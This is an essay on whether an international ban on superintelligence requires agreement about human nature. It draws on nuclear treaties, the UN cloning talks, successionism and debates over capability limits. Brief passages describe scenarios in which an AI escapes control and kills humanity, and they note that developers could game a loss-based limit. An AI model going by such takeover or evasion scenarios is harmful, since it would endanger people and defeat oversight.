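In Yudkowsky and Soares's Cold War example on the If Anyone Builds It site, East and West treated nuclear annihilation and ideological defeat as threats "different in kind", which allowed them to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and work together on non-proliferation. The example is relevant to human nature because Marxists and liberals disagreed about whether people have natural rights and how far changing the economy could change people. How much the example supports a ban on superintelligence depends on what the agreements required.

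The hotline required little of either government. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 their governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link. Either side could check that it worked by sending a test message. Neither gave up any weapons, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. The line was still useful during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when the two governments used it to explain their intentions and the movements of their fleets to each other.

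The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much more, mostly of countries without nuclear weapons. It let the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, while every other member promised never to acquire any. International inspectors check that promise by accounting for the uranium and plutonium in civilian facilities. In return, the other members got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

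The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's specific promise, to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, has held better than many people expected. In 1963 Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The treaty's vaguer promises have caused continual trouble. It sets no date for disarmament and no limit on how far a country may enrich uranium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Their 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each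 broke down over a single regional issue. The treaty remains in force despite these three failures in a row. Its members argue about fairness and security, but they have not had to agree about human nature.

The treaty has succeeded in good part because its terms can be checked. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are large and expensive. The checks have sometimes failed. Iraq, a member in good standing, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

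Mutual vulnerability explains the hotline better than it explains the treaty. Each superpower could destroy the other, so neither wanted a war to start by accident. Most of the countries that renounced the bomb were not in such a standoff. Some relied on an ally's weapons, some wanted help with reactors, and some expected their neighbours to copy them if they built a bomb. The treaty benefited the superpowers because it restrained everyone else without limiting their own arsenals.

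In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments knew what the weapon could do, but the talks failed because neither trusted the other enough to accept its order of steps. The failure is evidence against the idea that a shared danger is enough to produce an agreement. It is only weak evidence that the two governments needed a shared account of human nature, since governments with the same philosophy could have distrusted each other just as much.

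### The talks on human cloning

Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. They put the nucleus of an ordinary body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then grew the egg into an embryo. Doing this with human cells and implanting the embryo in a woman's womb would be reproductive cloning. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists would instead take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it, in the hope of growing tissue for patients. The two procedures are the same until the embryo exists.

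In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN for a treaty against reproductive cloning. They left out research cloning because they knew a wider ban could not win consensus, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). States hardly disagreed about reproductive cloning itself. In 2003 India's delegate said that all states agreed it should be banned, according to a UN record from the time. Yudkowsky and Soares urge campaigners to keep their demands similarly narrow.

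Other governments would not treat reproductive cloning and research cloning as separate questions. By 2003 there were two rival proposals. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other states wanted a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China and 11 others wanted one that prohibited reproductive cloning and let each country ban, suspend or regulate the rest. According to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017), compromise was difficult because some states feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly endorse research cloning, while states that wanted the research could not accept a total ban.

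This was a disagreement about who counts as a human being. Costa Rica's foreign minister objected to making human embryos "for the explicit purpose of destroying them", as the United Nations (2004) reported. If an embryo is already a human being, the narrow treaty would have let scientists create cloned human beings but forbidden anyone to bring them to birth, which is worse in one respect than having no treaty. If an embryo is instead a cluster of cells with no moral claims, the total ban would have sacrificed possible cures for nothing. Tauer (2004), in *International Policy Failures*, urged governments to separate the two issues and argue each on its merits, but for people in Costa Rica's position, separating them was already a substantial concession.

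The UN's own records give the votes:

| Date | Who voted | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Legal committee | Put off the subject for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Legal committee | Recommend a declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly | Adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The one-vote margin was only for a committee's recommendation to wait. Iran proposed the delay on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, saying that more time might produce a consensus. Belgium supported it because a vote on either treaty would be divisive. The full Assembly did not follow the recommendation. In December 2003 it put cloning on the next year's agenda without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

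In November 2004 delegates set aside a treaty for the time being and agreed to work on a nonbinding declaration. The declaration calls on governments to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government could read this as a ban on all human cloning, or only on the kinds it already considered incompatible with human dignity.

Some governments welcomed the ambiguity. Costa Rica and Nigeria, which opposed all cloning, supported the text, while Russia supported it hoping that states would allow therapeutic cloning. South Africa abstained and said that therapeutic cloning was consistent with the declaration because it aimed to protect human life. South Korea voted no, and its delegate objected that "human life" meant different things in different countries, cultures and religions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee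 Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Britain, China, India and Japan also voted no, although all four opposed reproductive cloning.

After the final vote, each side blamed the other. Britain's delegate said the Assembly had missed its chance at a treaty because of the "intransigence" of states that would not let others permit research, while Costa Rica's delegate said a small group had rejected any reference to human life (United Nations, 2005).

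The votes did not always reflect countries' views on the embryo. Norway and Canada had banned both kinds of cloning at home, yet both voted against the declaration. Norway's delegate explained that the text did not have everyone's support. But disagreement about the embryo was the main obstacle to consensus, and it remained one. From 2008 to 2011, UNESCO considered a new treaty against reproductive cloning. The outgoing chair of its bioethics committee then concluded that consensus would always be impossible, because the issue was fundamentally a philosophical one about the status of the early embryo. Langlois reports more agreement on the need for a ban in 2015, but no practical progress towards one.

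Lin (2026) notes in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* that there is still no evidence that anyone has cloned a human being. The failure of the talks has therefore done little harm so far. Many countries passed their own bans, and animal cloning failed so often that even most people who saw nothing wrong with the idea of human cloning agreed it would be unethical to try it.

### How a ban on superintelligence compares

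The cases differ in how specific the agreement was, whether anyone could check compliance, whether a breach endangered everyone, and whether governments could ban the act they feared without also having to rule on another act they disagreed about.

| | Universal Declaration | Hotline and Non-Proliferation Treaty | Cloning talks | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | Low in most articles | High, except on disarmament and peaceful uses | High in the first proposal, low in the final text | Clear aim, uncertain boundary |
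| Verifiability | Outsiders can document abuses but cannot compel a remedy | High for the hotline, fairly high for nuclear material | Low, because a small laboratory is enough | Fairly high for large computing clusters, low for research |
| Mutual danger | Low, since the victims are usually a government's own people | High between the superpowers | Low | Very high if humans lose control, but many dispute the risk |
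| Separability | Varies by article | Partial, since enrichment serves both power stations and bombs | Technically easy, morally impossible for many states | Partial |

The French and German proposal failed even though states knew exactly what it would forbid. Some rejected it because of what it would still allow. In 1946, mutual danger was not enough to secure an agreement either. Three cases cannot establish a general law, but they suggest that accounts of human nature are most likely to cause trouble when people disagree about whom a rule should protect. A rule about embryos is hard to write without deciding what a person is, whereas inspectors can weigh plutonium without settling that question.

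Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Pro-Human AI Declaration consists mostly of abstract principles. Campaigners can hold signatories to those principles, as dissidents did with the Helsinki Accords, but that method takes time. The Accords were signed in 1975, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe did not fall until 1989. If a company broke its promises and built an uncontrollable superintelligence, nobody would be in a position to shame it afterwards.

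The prohibition itself is closer to Gardner's rule about unwilling patients because it forbids a particular thing. Her argument from Nietzsche also threatens the prohibition less. Nietzsche despised the compassion behind human rights, but people don't need compassion to object to their own deaths. Self-preservation will not be enough to support the coalition's other aims, such as protecting workers in another country or keeping future generations free.

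Nuclear weapons are the best comparison for verification. Advanced AI chips resemble enriched uranium in some ways, since few factories can make them and large clusters use a lot of electricity. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose relies on this to monitor every chip cluster above a certain size. But a thief who steals the design of a bomb still needs uranium, whereas someone who copies a finished AI model can run it on any sufficiently powerful set of chips. Uranium also doesn't get easier to turn into a bomb every year in the way that better methods may reduce the number of chips developers need, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit for AI.

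The political comparison is less encouraging. Governments had seen Hiroshima, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the leading powers keep what they had, while a ban on superintelligence would ask the United States and China to stop short of something both may want. Such a ban is closer to the failed proposal of 1946 than to the agreements Yudkowsky and Soares cite. However, the United States did not expect to lose control of its bomb, so it believed it was safer with the bomb than without it. A government that believed it could not control a superintelligence would have no such reason to keep its lead, and this important difference could help Yudkowsky and Soares.

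In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, similar to the hotline, and to hold further talks on risks and benefits. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for all AI, and the Chinese government called it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments could evidently work together without sharing a name for the technology. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI, and a channel for reporting accidents does not require either country to slow down.

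The cloning talks show most clearly how a coalition against superintelligence might fail. Almost everyone opposed reproductive cloning, but some governments wanted the medical benefits promised by research cloning, which others considered wrong. A similar split could arise over building a superintelligence that humans can control. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on development until certain conditions are met. Someone who thinks even a safe superintelligence would degrade humanity could object that this approves of building one later. Costa Rica and its allies objected on similar grounds to a treaty that would ban only reproductive cloning. A more immediate dispute concerns useful AI systems that the ban might cover.

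Two differences favour the coalition. People who would welcome a safe superintelligence and people who would refuse one can support the same ban for now, because nobody can yet offer one. Governments negotiating over cloning could not put off the question of the embryo, since research cloning was already legal in Britain and Japan had decided in 2004 to permit it. The stakes are also higher. Refusing the narrow cloning treaty on principle risked, at worst, the birth of some cloned children, whereas a government that refused a ban on superintelligence because it disliked the exit conditions might be risking everyone's life, and would have much more reason to compromise.

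In the final vote on cloning, 84 states supported the declaration, but they could not bind Britain, China, Japan or South Korea, which wanted to allow the research. A treaty on superintelligence would face the same difficulty. Dozens of governments without advanced AI companies could sign it and change very little, while the agreement of the United States and China would matter more than all the other signatures together.

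## Does a ban on superintelligence already take a side on what human beings are?

The cloning talks failed mainly because governments could not write the rule without deciding whether an embryo is a human being. A ban on superintelligence may have a similar problem. Its supporters want to stop machines from replacing humanity, so they must think humanity is worth keeping, and they need some idea of what would count as replacing it. If their reasons make sense only under one view of human nature, the coalition has already taken a side in the argument it hoped to avoid.

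### What the signatories accepted

The Future of Life Institute complains in its preamble to the Pro-Human AI Declaration of an "influential fringe" that "even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". The phrase groups transhumanists, who want to alter humanity, with successionists, who want or accept its replacement, although many transhumanists don't want anybody to disappear. The institute links at the foot of the document to "The Merge", a blog post in which Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, discussed joining people to machines. But only the institute signed the preamble, and none of the declaration's 33 principles mentions human enhancement. The word "dignity" also appears only in the preamble, which doesn't explain what gives people dignity.

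The principles do make some claims about how people should live. One describes family, friendship, faith communities and local connections as "foundational relationships that give life meaning". A hermit or a scientist who lives for her work might reject this. But the principle doesn't rank these relationships, so an atheist with close friends can accept it as easily as a pastor can. Another principle protects the "essential experiences" that children need for healthy development, which presupposes a view of how a child ought to grow up, as ordinary child protection laws do.

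Under the principle on personhood, AI systems should not be granted legal personhood, and developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood". The second part would be pointless if no machine could deserve personhood. A signatory can therefore agree with Hinton that non-biological things might be "beings like us" and still want nobody to make them.

However, the refusal of legal personhood has no exception. If a company broke the design rule and built a machine that deserved to be a legal person, governments would still have to refuse it that status. Someone who thinks only humans have souls will see no injustice in this, but someone who thinks moral standing depends on feelings and interests may see a grave one, unless the law protected the machine in some other way, as it protects animals.

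The principle headed "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable" has no exception either. The prohibition on superintelligence would end once its conditions were met, but humanity would have to stay in control permanently, even of a superintelligence that had passed every test. Someone who wants a pause but thinks humans should one day share power with wiser minds can sign the Declaration only by reading "the spirit" of its principles generously.

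The 2025 Statement assumes much less. Its demand doesn't mention family, faith or personhood. Its conditions imply that people's safety matters and that the public should have a say, and someone who longs for superintelligence can agree with both. One signatory explains in an online essay, *The perpetual technological cage*, that they signed because, without a global consensus, "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't". Someone who thought superintelligence would degrade humanity would not worry about missing the upside. According to Hardin, the institute's announcement of the Statement looks forward to a "pro-human AI renaissance", but the signatories did not have to endorse that.

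### People outside the coalition

Both texts exclude successionists who would let AI take over now. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton's view that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it, although the machines may "displace us from existence". The If Anyone Builds It site quotes him asking, on another occasion, whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. He said that humans had succeeded many predecessors and that it was "kind of arrogant" to think their own form should last for ever.

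Sutton is probably right that evolution isn't guaranteed to end with humans. But that is no more a reason to welcome a violent succession than the fact that everyone dies is a reason to welcome murder. The claim that succession is inevitable is a forecast, and a successful pause would at least delay succession.

Other successionists hope for different things. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly told Elon Musk that humans would merge with machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and that the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found the pro-technology movement called effective accelerationism, wants intelligence to spread and feels no special loyalty to its biological form. Daniel Faggella, who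 runs an AI research firm, hopes for a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future.

Page's contest and Faggella's hope lead to different policies. Page's view that whatever wins is best gives no reason to wait. But someone who, like Faggella, would accept only a worthy successor could want a pause to find out how to build one. The coalition therefore excludes fewer successionists than it might seem to, though some of those it excludes build or fund AI.

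Transhumanists are harder to place. In "The Merge" (2017), Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-computer links all to arrive. *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, Brian Boyd's essay in The New Atlantis, quotes this as a plan to avoid conflict between humans and machines by eliminating the difference between them. Someone who shares Altman's hope can still support a pause, since they have good reason to want a superintelligence to be safe before they merge with it.

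Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to transhumanism than to most of their religious allies. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they write that humanity should build superintelligence "someday". They care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values very different from human ones. They want humanity to explore new worlds and transform itself, and they call a future locked forever into the values of 21st-century humans "outright dystopian". Toscano would see some of this as part of the project he is fighting.

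Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a prohibition, believe neither that human nature is fixed nor that only humans matter. This is good evidence that a prohibition does not depend on either belief. It also suggests trouble later, because they want the pause to lead eventually to a future in which humans live beside new kinds of mind, and many of their allies hope that no such future arrives.

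### If the successor were not bleak

Yudkowsky and Soares's test for allies is easy to pass because it asks only about replacement by "something bleak". The If Anyone Builds It site gives their reasons for expecting a bleak successor:

- A superintelligence might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy whatever it built.
- A conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds.
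- Most possible minds do not value variety. One that got there first would probably take every resource within reach and leave no room for other civilisations, human or alien.

Soares illustrates this with a parable in which a program that predicts words becomes superintelligent, burns the biosphere for fuel and spreads from star to star. It fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human shapes say things that satisfy drives the program picked up in training. The shows are endlessly complex, and no two are alike, but they have no audience. Soares is answering people who think that any sufficiently intelligent successor would create something valuable, or that complexity is valuable in itself.

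This argument works as an objection to rushing, even for someone with no loyalty to the human species. But it rests on forecasts about what an AI would want and whether it would feel anything. It gives a successionist reason to think only that a good successor is unlikely under present conditions. If researchers could build a conscious, kind and curious successor that would fill the galaxy with happy lives, the future would no longer be "bleak", and people would have to say whether replacement was still wrong.

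A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* explains why this is awkward. Once you say what makes human life valuable, you have "opened yourself up to replacement of humans being objectively optimal". If the answer is consciousness, joy or creativity, a machine might have more of it. The commenter agrees that many versions of successionism are obviously bad, but thinks it is illegitimate to rule out all possible versions now.

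People can answer the problem in at least three ways. A Christian who traces human worth to God can say that no amount of joy elsewhere could outweigh it. Someone else may appeal to loyalty, as parents do when they save their own child before a more talented stranger. A third answer is that killing people or taking over their world without their consent is wrong, whatever comes afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares give this answer. They endorse building minds that surpass humanity but call killing everyone who stands in the way "supervillain behavior".

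Their answer requires the least agreement about human nature, but it applies only to replacement by force. It gives no reason to object if people gradually and willingly let machines replace them, whereas the Christian answer and the appeal to loyalty might both give one.

### Habermas on the limits of neutrality

Rawls wanted a democracy's laws to be independent of any one worldview. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, accepts this but argues that it has a limit. He was writing mainly about genetic engineering. His argument runs roughly as follows:

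1. Citizens with different ideas of the good life can still agree on rules that serve everyone's equal interest, and philosophers should confine themselves to those rules.
2. Such rules make sense only among people who see themselves as the authors of their own lives and see each other as equals.
3. Some technologies could weaken that way of seeing themselves.
4. When one does, nobody can stay neutral about whether people should keep it, because the rules of a neutral state depend on it.

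He writes that at that point philosophy "can no longer avoid taking a substantive position". He calls the subject a "species ethics" because it concerns how humans understand themselves as humans rather than as Germans, Catholics or parents.

Habermas's main example is a couple who choose their child's genetic traits to suit their own taste. A daughter can argue with her parents about her upbringing and reject what they taught her, but she cannot do the same with her genome. Her parents have made an irreversible decision about what she is, as people normally do only with things, and Habermas thinks she may no longer feel that she is their equal. He makes an exception for treatment that prevents extreme suffering, because doctors can reasonably assume that the child would have agreed to it.

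Critics have disputed Habermas's argument for more than twenty years. *Ruptured formalism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, treats it as a sudden and radical departure from his earlier restraint in making claims about the good life, while *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* reconstructs parts of the book in light of the many objections. An obvious objection is that a child whose parents chose nothing is also stuck with her genes. Habermas would reply that her genes result from chance rather than somebody else's wishes. Whether living with somebody else's wishes would trouble people is partly a psychological question, and he says only that he suspects it would.

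Superintelligence hardly features in the book. Habermas mentions the prospect of intelligent robots ousting humans, but he calls such speculation "adolescent" and uses it only as an extreme example of what might change people's idea of themselves. His argument still extends naturally to superintelligence. A company that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would be making an irreversible decision for everyone, including people not yet born, and none of them could hold the company to account. The argument might also protect the AI itself. If an AI were a person, its developers would have chosen its character far more thoroughly than parents could choose a child's. That is a reason, even for people who don't believe in souls, not to design AI systems that deserve personhood.

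If Habermas is right, a ban on superintelligence does take a side, because it favours people who want to go on living as free and equal authors of their lives over people who would give that up for something else. But he thinks nearly everyone is already on this side. He says the great religions and the humanist traditions converge on a "minimal ethical self-understanding of the species". He is probably too generous about their history, since many religious traditions accepted slavery for centuries, but most of them now reject it.

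His limit on neutrality is also narrower than it may appear. Habermas thought a neutral state could not adopt the view that an embryo has the full dignity of a person, because citizens can reasonably disagree about it. So he would not have accepted that view as a basis for the ban Costa Rica wanted, although he had other reasons to worry about embryo research. By the same reasoning, a state could ban a technology that would end human self-government without deciding whether machines can have souls.

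### A humanism to safeguard or to create

Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers in the industrial age. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", which assumes that there is already something to safeguard. In Catholic teaching, human dignity comes from God, so people can't vote it away and machines can't earn more of it. Anna Su wants more of this kind of account, and complains that the encyclical should have gone deeper into what it means to be human.

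Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) appeared three days after the Vatican released the encyclical. Its subheading reads "we need to create a new humanism before the 'AI successionists' win". The essay draws on Shannon Vallor and rejects the idea that humans have a fixed blueprint to protect. On this view, people have to keep working out what they should become, and the danger is that a machine, or the company that owns it, will decide for them.

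The encyclical and the essay give people different reasons to resist the same successionists. The difference would matter if a drug doubled people's intelligence. Someone who rejects a fixed blueprint for human nature could not object to the drug merely because it changed that nature, but could ask who had chosen the change and whether people could refuse it. A Catholic would ask both questions and also whether the drug respected what God had made.

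The Vox essay's subheading suggests that people need a new humanism to defeat successionism. If so, the sufficiency claim is wrong, because fear of death will not be enough. This is plausible in the long run, since a safe and friendly successor would remove the fear without answering the successionists' case. It is less plausible now, because a voter who has never thought about humanism can still refuse to let a company build something that may kill her children.

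### Superhuman at what?

Vallor also objects to the word "superhuman", which affects how the coalition can describe what it wants to ban. In her 2024 Noema essay, she criticizes both enthusiasts and doomsayers for using it. She thinks it devalues human agency and blurs the difference between conscious minds and the tools people have built to mirror them. She asked Bengio how a system without empathy, conscious self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster, and added, "Aren't *we* more than that?"

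Vallor traces the problem to a change in how researchers define their goal. For decades, she writes, they measured artificial general intelligence against human minds as a whole. Bengio measures it by results. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* calls an AI superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and the Statement's preamble uses nearly the same test. Vallor fears that people who accept this test will come to see a person as a bundle of tasks, and then find it natural to think that a better bundle should take over. If she is right, campaigners who warn about superhuman machines are spreading the idea that makes successionism attractive.

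Her complaint was about what the comparison leaves out, so the large gains in AI capability since she wrote do not refute it. A better reply is that superintelligence can be defined by what a machine does without implying anything about what people are. A crane can lift more than any human, and nobody treats that as a claim about human nature. Bengio also separates ability from danger, calling an AI "superdangerous" only if it is superhuman and would pose a significant threat to humanity. Inspectors need something they can test, and performance is easier to test than wisdom.

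The reply is weaker when campaigners go beyond definitions. The Statement's preamble warns of "human economic obsolescence". It is odd to describe human beings as obsolete, as one might describe a skill or a job, unless their work is what makes them valuable.

Some Christians make the same criticism and reach a more hopeful conclusion. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* describes a ten-hour package-sorting contest in May 2026 between a humanoid robot and Aimé Gérard, an intern at the company that makes the robot. Gérard sorted 12,924 packages, only 192 more than the robot. The essay argues that anyone who took comfort from his win had already made the mistake of putting people and machines on one scale, which it calls "commensurability". People who defend human worth this way have to win again each time the machine improves.

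The essay grounds human dignity in the image of God, as Lennox does, and treats AI as a divine gift that can help people build and govern a populous world. It criticises Christians who think a good life has to be small and rural, and reads the story of Babel as a warning against refusing to spread across the earth, not against technology. Lennox and the essay thus agree about human nature but differ in their attitude to AI. People who agree about the image of God still have to decide whether a particular machine serves people or endangers them, and they can't settle that by theology alone.

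Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful but unreliable AI is dangerous and that governments urgently need to control it better. The coalition should want allies like her, but its vocabulary may be putting them off. Campaigners could fix much of this by changing the wording. A law could cover systems that pass certain tests of capability and that nobody can reliably control, without calling them superior to human beings.

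### Who gets to be "we"?

Boyd objects to the idea that anyone can decide about AI on behalf of humanity as a whole. He argues that people cannot say what "we" want from AI until they have settled who "we" are. In The New Atlantis, he recommends what the novelist Neal Stephenson called "Amistics", the practice of choosing technologies deliberately, as the Amish do. Amish communities ask whether each new device, from roller skates to power tools, fits their rule of life, and different communities reach different answers. Boyd wants families, congregations and schools to approach AI the same way, starting from their own view of "human nature and flourishing".

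He distrusts attempts to speak for everyone, even careful ones. His best example is an OpenAI-funded experiment by the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group. The researchers asked 500 people how ChatGPT should answer difficult moral questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot repeatedly asked participants what values lay behind their answers, and other participants voted on which value was wiser in a given case. Afterward, 89% of participants agreed that the researchers had fairly described the value they preferred, even where it had lost the vote.

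Boyd admires the project but doubts its results are neutral. In one test, a researcher posed as the parent of a boy who hated his Ritalin and was bored at school. The resulting chatbot suggested the parent consider what a good day at school would look like for the boy. Boyd says he might have advised a fellow father to take the boy out of school altogether, and he cannot imagine OpenAI allowing that answer. He quotes Alasdair MacIntyre's view that power belongs to those who decide which alternatives other people may choose between.

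The warning applies to the coalition as well as to AI companies. The Future of Life Institute chose who came to New Orleans, and it wrote or commissioned many of the poll questions it cites as evidence of public support. A referendum on ending the pause would raise the same worry, since whoever wrote the question would have some influence over the answer.

Boyd also criticises Yudkowsky's demand to "shut it down". No reader has the power to do so, and Boyd thinks the demand distracts communities from what they can decide for themselves. Focusing on local decisions is fair advice about chatbots and smartphones, but it does not help with superintelligence, because an Amish village that refuses every computer would still die if a laboratory elsewhere lost control of a superintelligent system. Boyd accepts a common rule in the similar case of lethal autonomous weapons. He wants a complete ban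 or, if that proves impossible, a rule that lets AI target tanks but not people. Rival powers would not have to adopt one another's way of life to follow such a rule, and Boyd thinks they could see it as mutually beneficial.

A ban on superintelligence could likewise protect communities' freedom to choose, though it wouldn't protect every community equally. A community that hoped to build superintelligence would lose that option. But if it built one that escaped control, everybody else would lose every choice, which is a good reason to accept the smaller loss.

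Opponents of restrictions also claim to be on humanity's side. In *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, Siefring argues that the most pro-human societies have been those that adopted new tools and governed them wisely. His examples include antibiotics and the printing press, and he expects AI to help diagnose disease in rural areas and tutor children whose parents could never have afforded a tutor. He wants safeguards against credible risks, but warns against letting precaution become "paralysis".

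Siefring and the coalition disagree less about human beings than you would think from their slogans. He calls AI "a tool that extends human reach", and the Declaration's supporters want it to be that. He is confident that people can govern the tools they create. If that holds for superintelligence, which he doesn't discuss, there is little to fear from it, but if Bengio is right, superintelligence would not be a tool at all. Their dispute is about what superintelligence would do, and calling either position "pro-human" doesn't help settle it.

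### A thin commitment

Supporters of a ban can answer most of these objections by asserting as little as possible, as Rawls advised. They need only hold that humans should survive and decide their own future, which Christians, utilitarians and transhumanists can all believe for their own reasons. This is a value judgement, so it isn't completely neutral, but it doesn't specify what gives human beings their worth. Laws against murder are likewise not neutral towards people who think murder is good, but no one needs a theory of the person to support them.

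The commitment has two parts, survival and self-government, and they do not always go together. Here are four imaginary futures:

| Future | Do humans survive? | Do humans decide? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine kills everyone and fills the galaxy with puppet shows | No | No |
| A machine kills everyone and founds a happy, conscious civilisation | No | No |
| A kind machine rules, and people live long, comfortable lives | Yes | No |
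| Over centuries, people freely merge with machines until no unaltered human is left | Disputed | Yes |

The commitment rules out both the happy civilisation and the puppet shows, because each begins with a massacre. It therefore excludes more people than Yudkowsky and Soares's question about a bleak successor does, but only those who would accept the killing or forced displacement of humanity for the sake of what came next.

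The commitment clearly takes a side in the harder case of the kind ruler, since it treats self-government as worth having even when someone else would govern better. Most democratic constitutions take the same side.

The coalition's main dispute is about the merged descendants. A transhumanist may see them as humanity's greatest success, since people chose every step and the descendants are flourishing. Toscano would probably say that mankind had consented to its own extinction. The commitment cannot settle this dispute because it does not specify who counts as human or whether one generation may make such a choice for all later ones. A law regulating merging would have to specify both.

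A pause on superintelligence does not yet need a shared view of human nature, because the present danger is that a company will create one of the first three futures without asking anybody. Many ordinary people seem to want both protection from that danger and the chance to become something more. Figures from Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey imply that at least 17% of respondents both opposed building superhuman AI, at least until someone proves it safe, and thought that expanding human capabilities and consciousness would be a good reason to build it.

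The thin commitment is enough to support the 2025 Statement and excludes very few people, but it cannot support everything in the Declaration. Permanent human control and an unconditional refusal of AI personhood would bind people long after the danger of an uncontrolled superintelligence had passed. Yudkowsky and Soares's hopes for the future give them reason to object to both.

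## Can the coalition agree on what the pause covers and when it ends?

People who share a commitment to human survival and self-government can agree on a one-sentence demand, but no court could enforce it. A law or treaty has to specify which systems it forbids, what would end the ban and who bears the cost. Disagreements about these decisions may concern facts (what will happen), procedure (who should be trusted to decide), values (how to rank the same goods) or human nature (what a human being is). Research can sometimes settle the facts, and opponents often bargain over procedure and values. Human nature is harder to bargain over, as the cloning talks showed, so it matters how many of the decisions depend on it.

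### Where superintelligence begins

Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that he doesn't think superintelligence has one standard definition. He uses the word for a system that is better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined, which is a stricter definition than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence.

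Whichever definition a government chooses, nobody can confirm that a system meets it until someone has built it, and by then the ban has failed. A workable law has to stop developers earlier, at a point they can measure. How early depends partly on when control would start to fail, which researchers disagree about, and partly on values, because a wide margin of safety would forbid useful systems.

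In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Pachocki's measure applies only to pretraining. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

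loss = the average of −ln p over the whole text

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss, so a limit on capability would be a minimum loss that developers promise not to go below.

In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Eight days later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure, calling it the company's "closest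 approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised loss as a research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his reasons and figures:

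1. Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
2. Developers could alter their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
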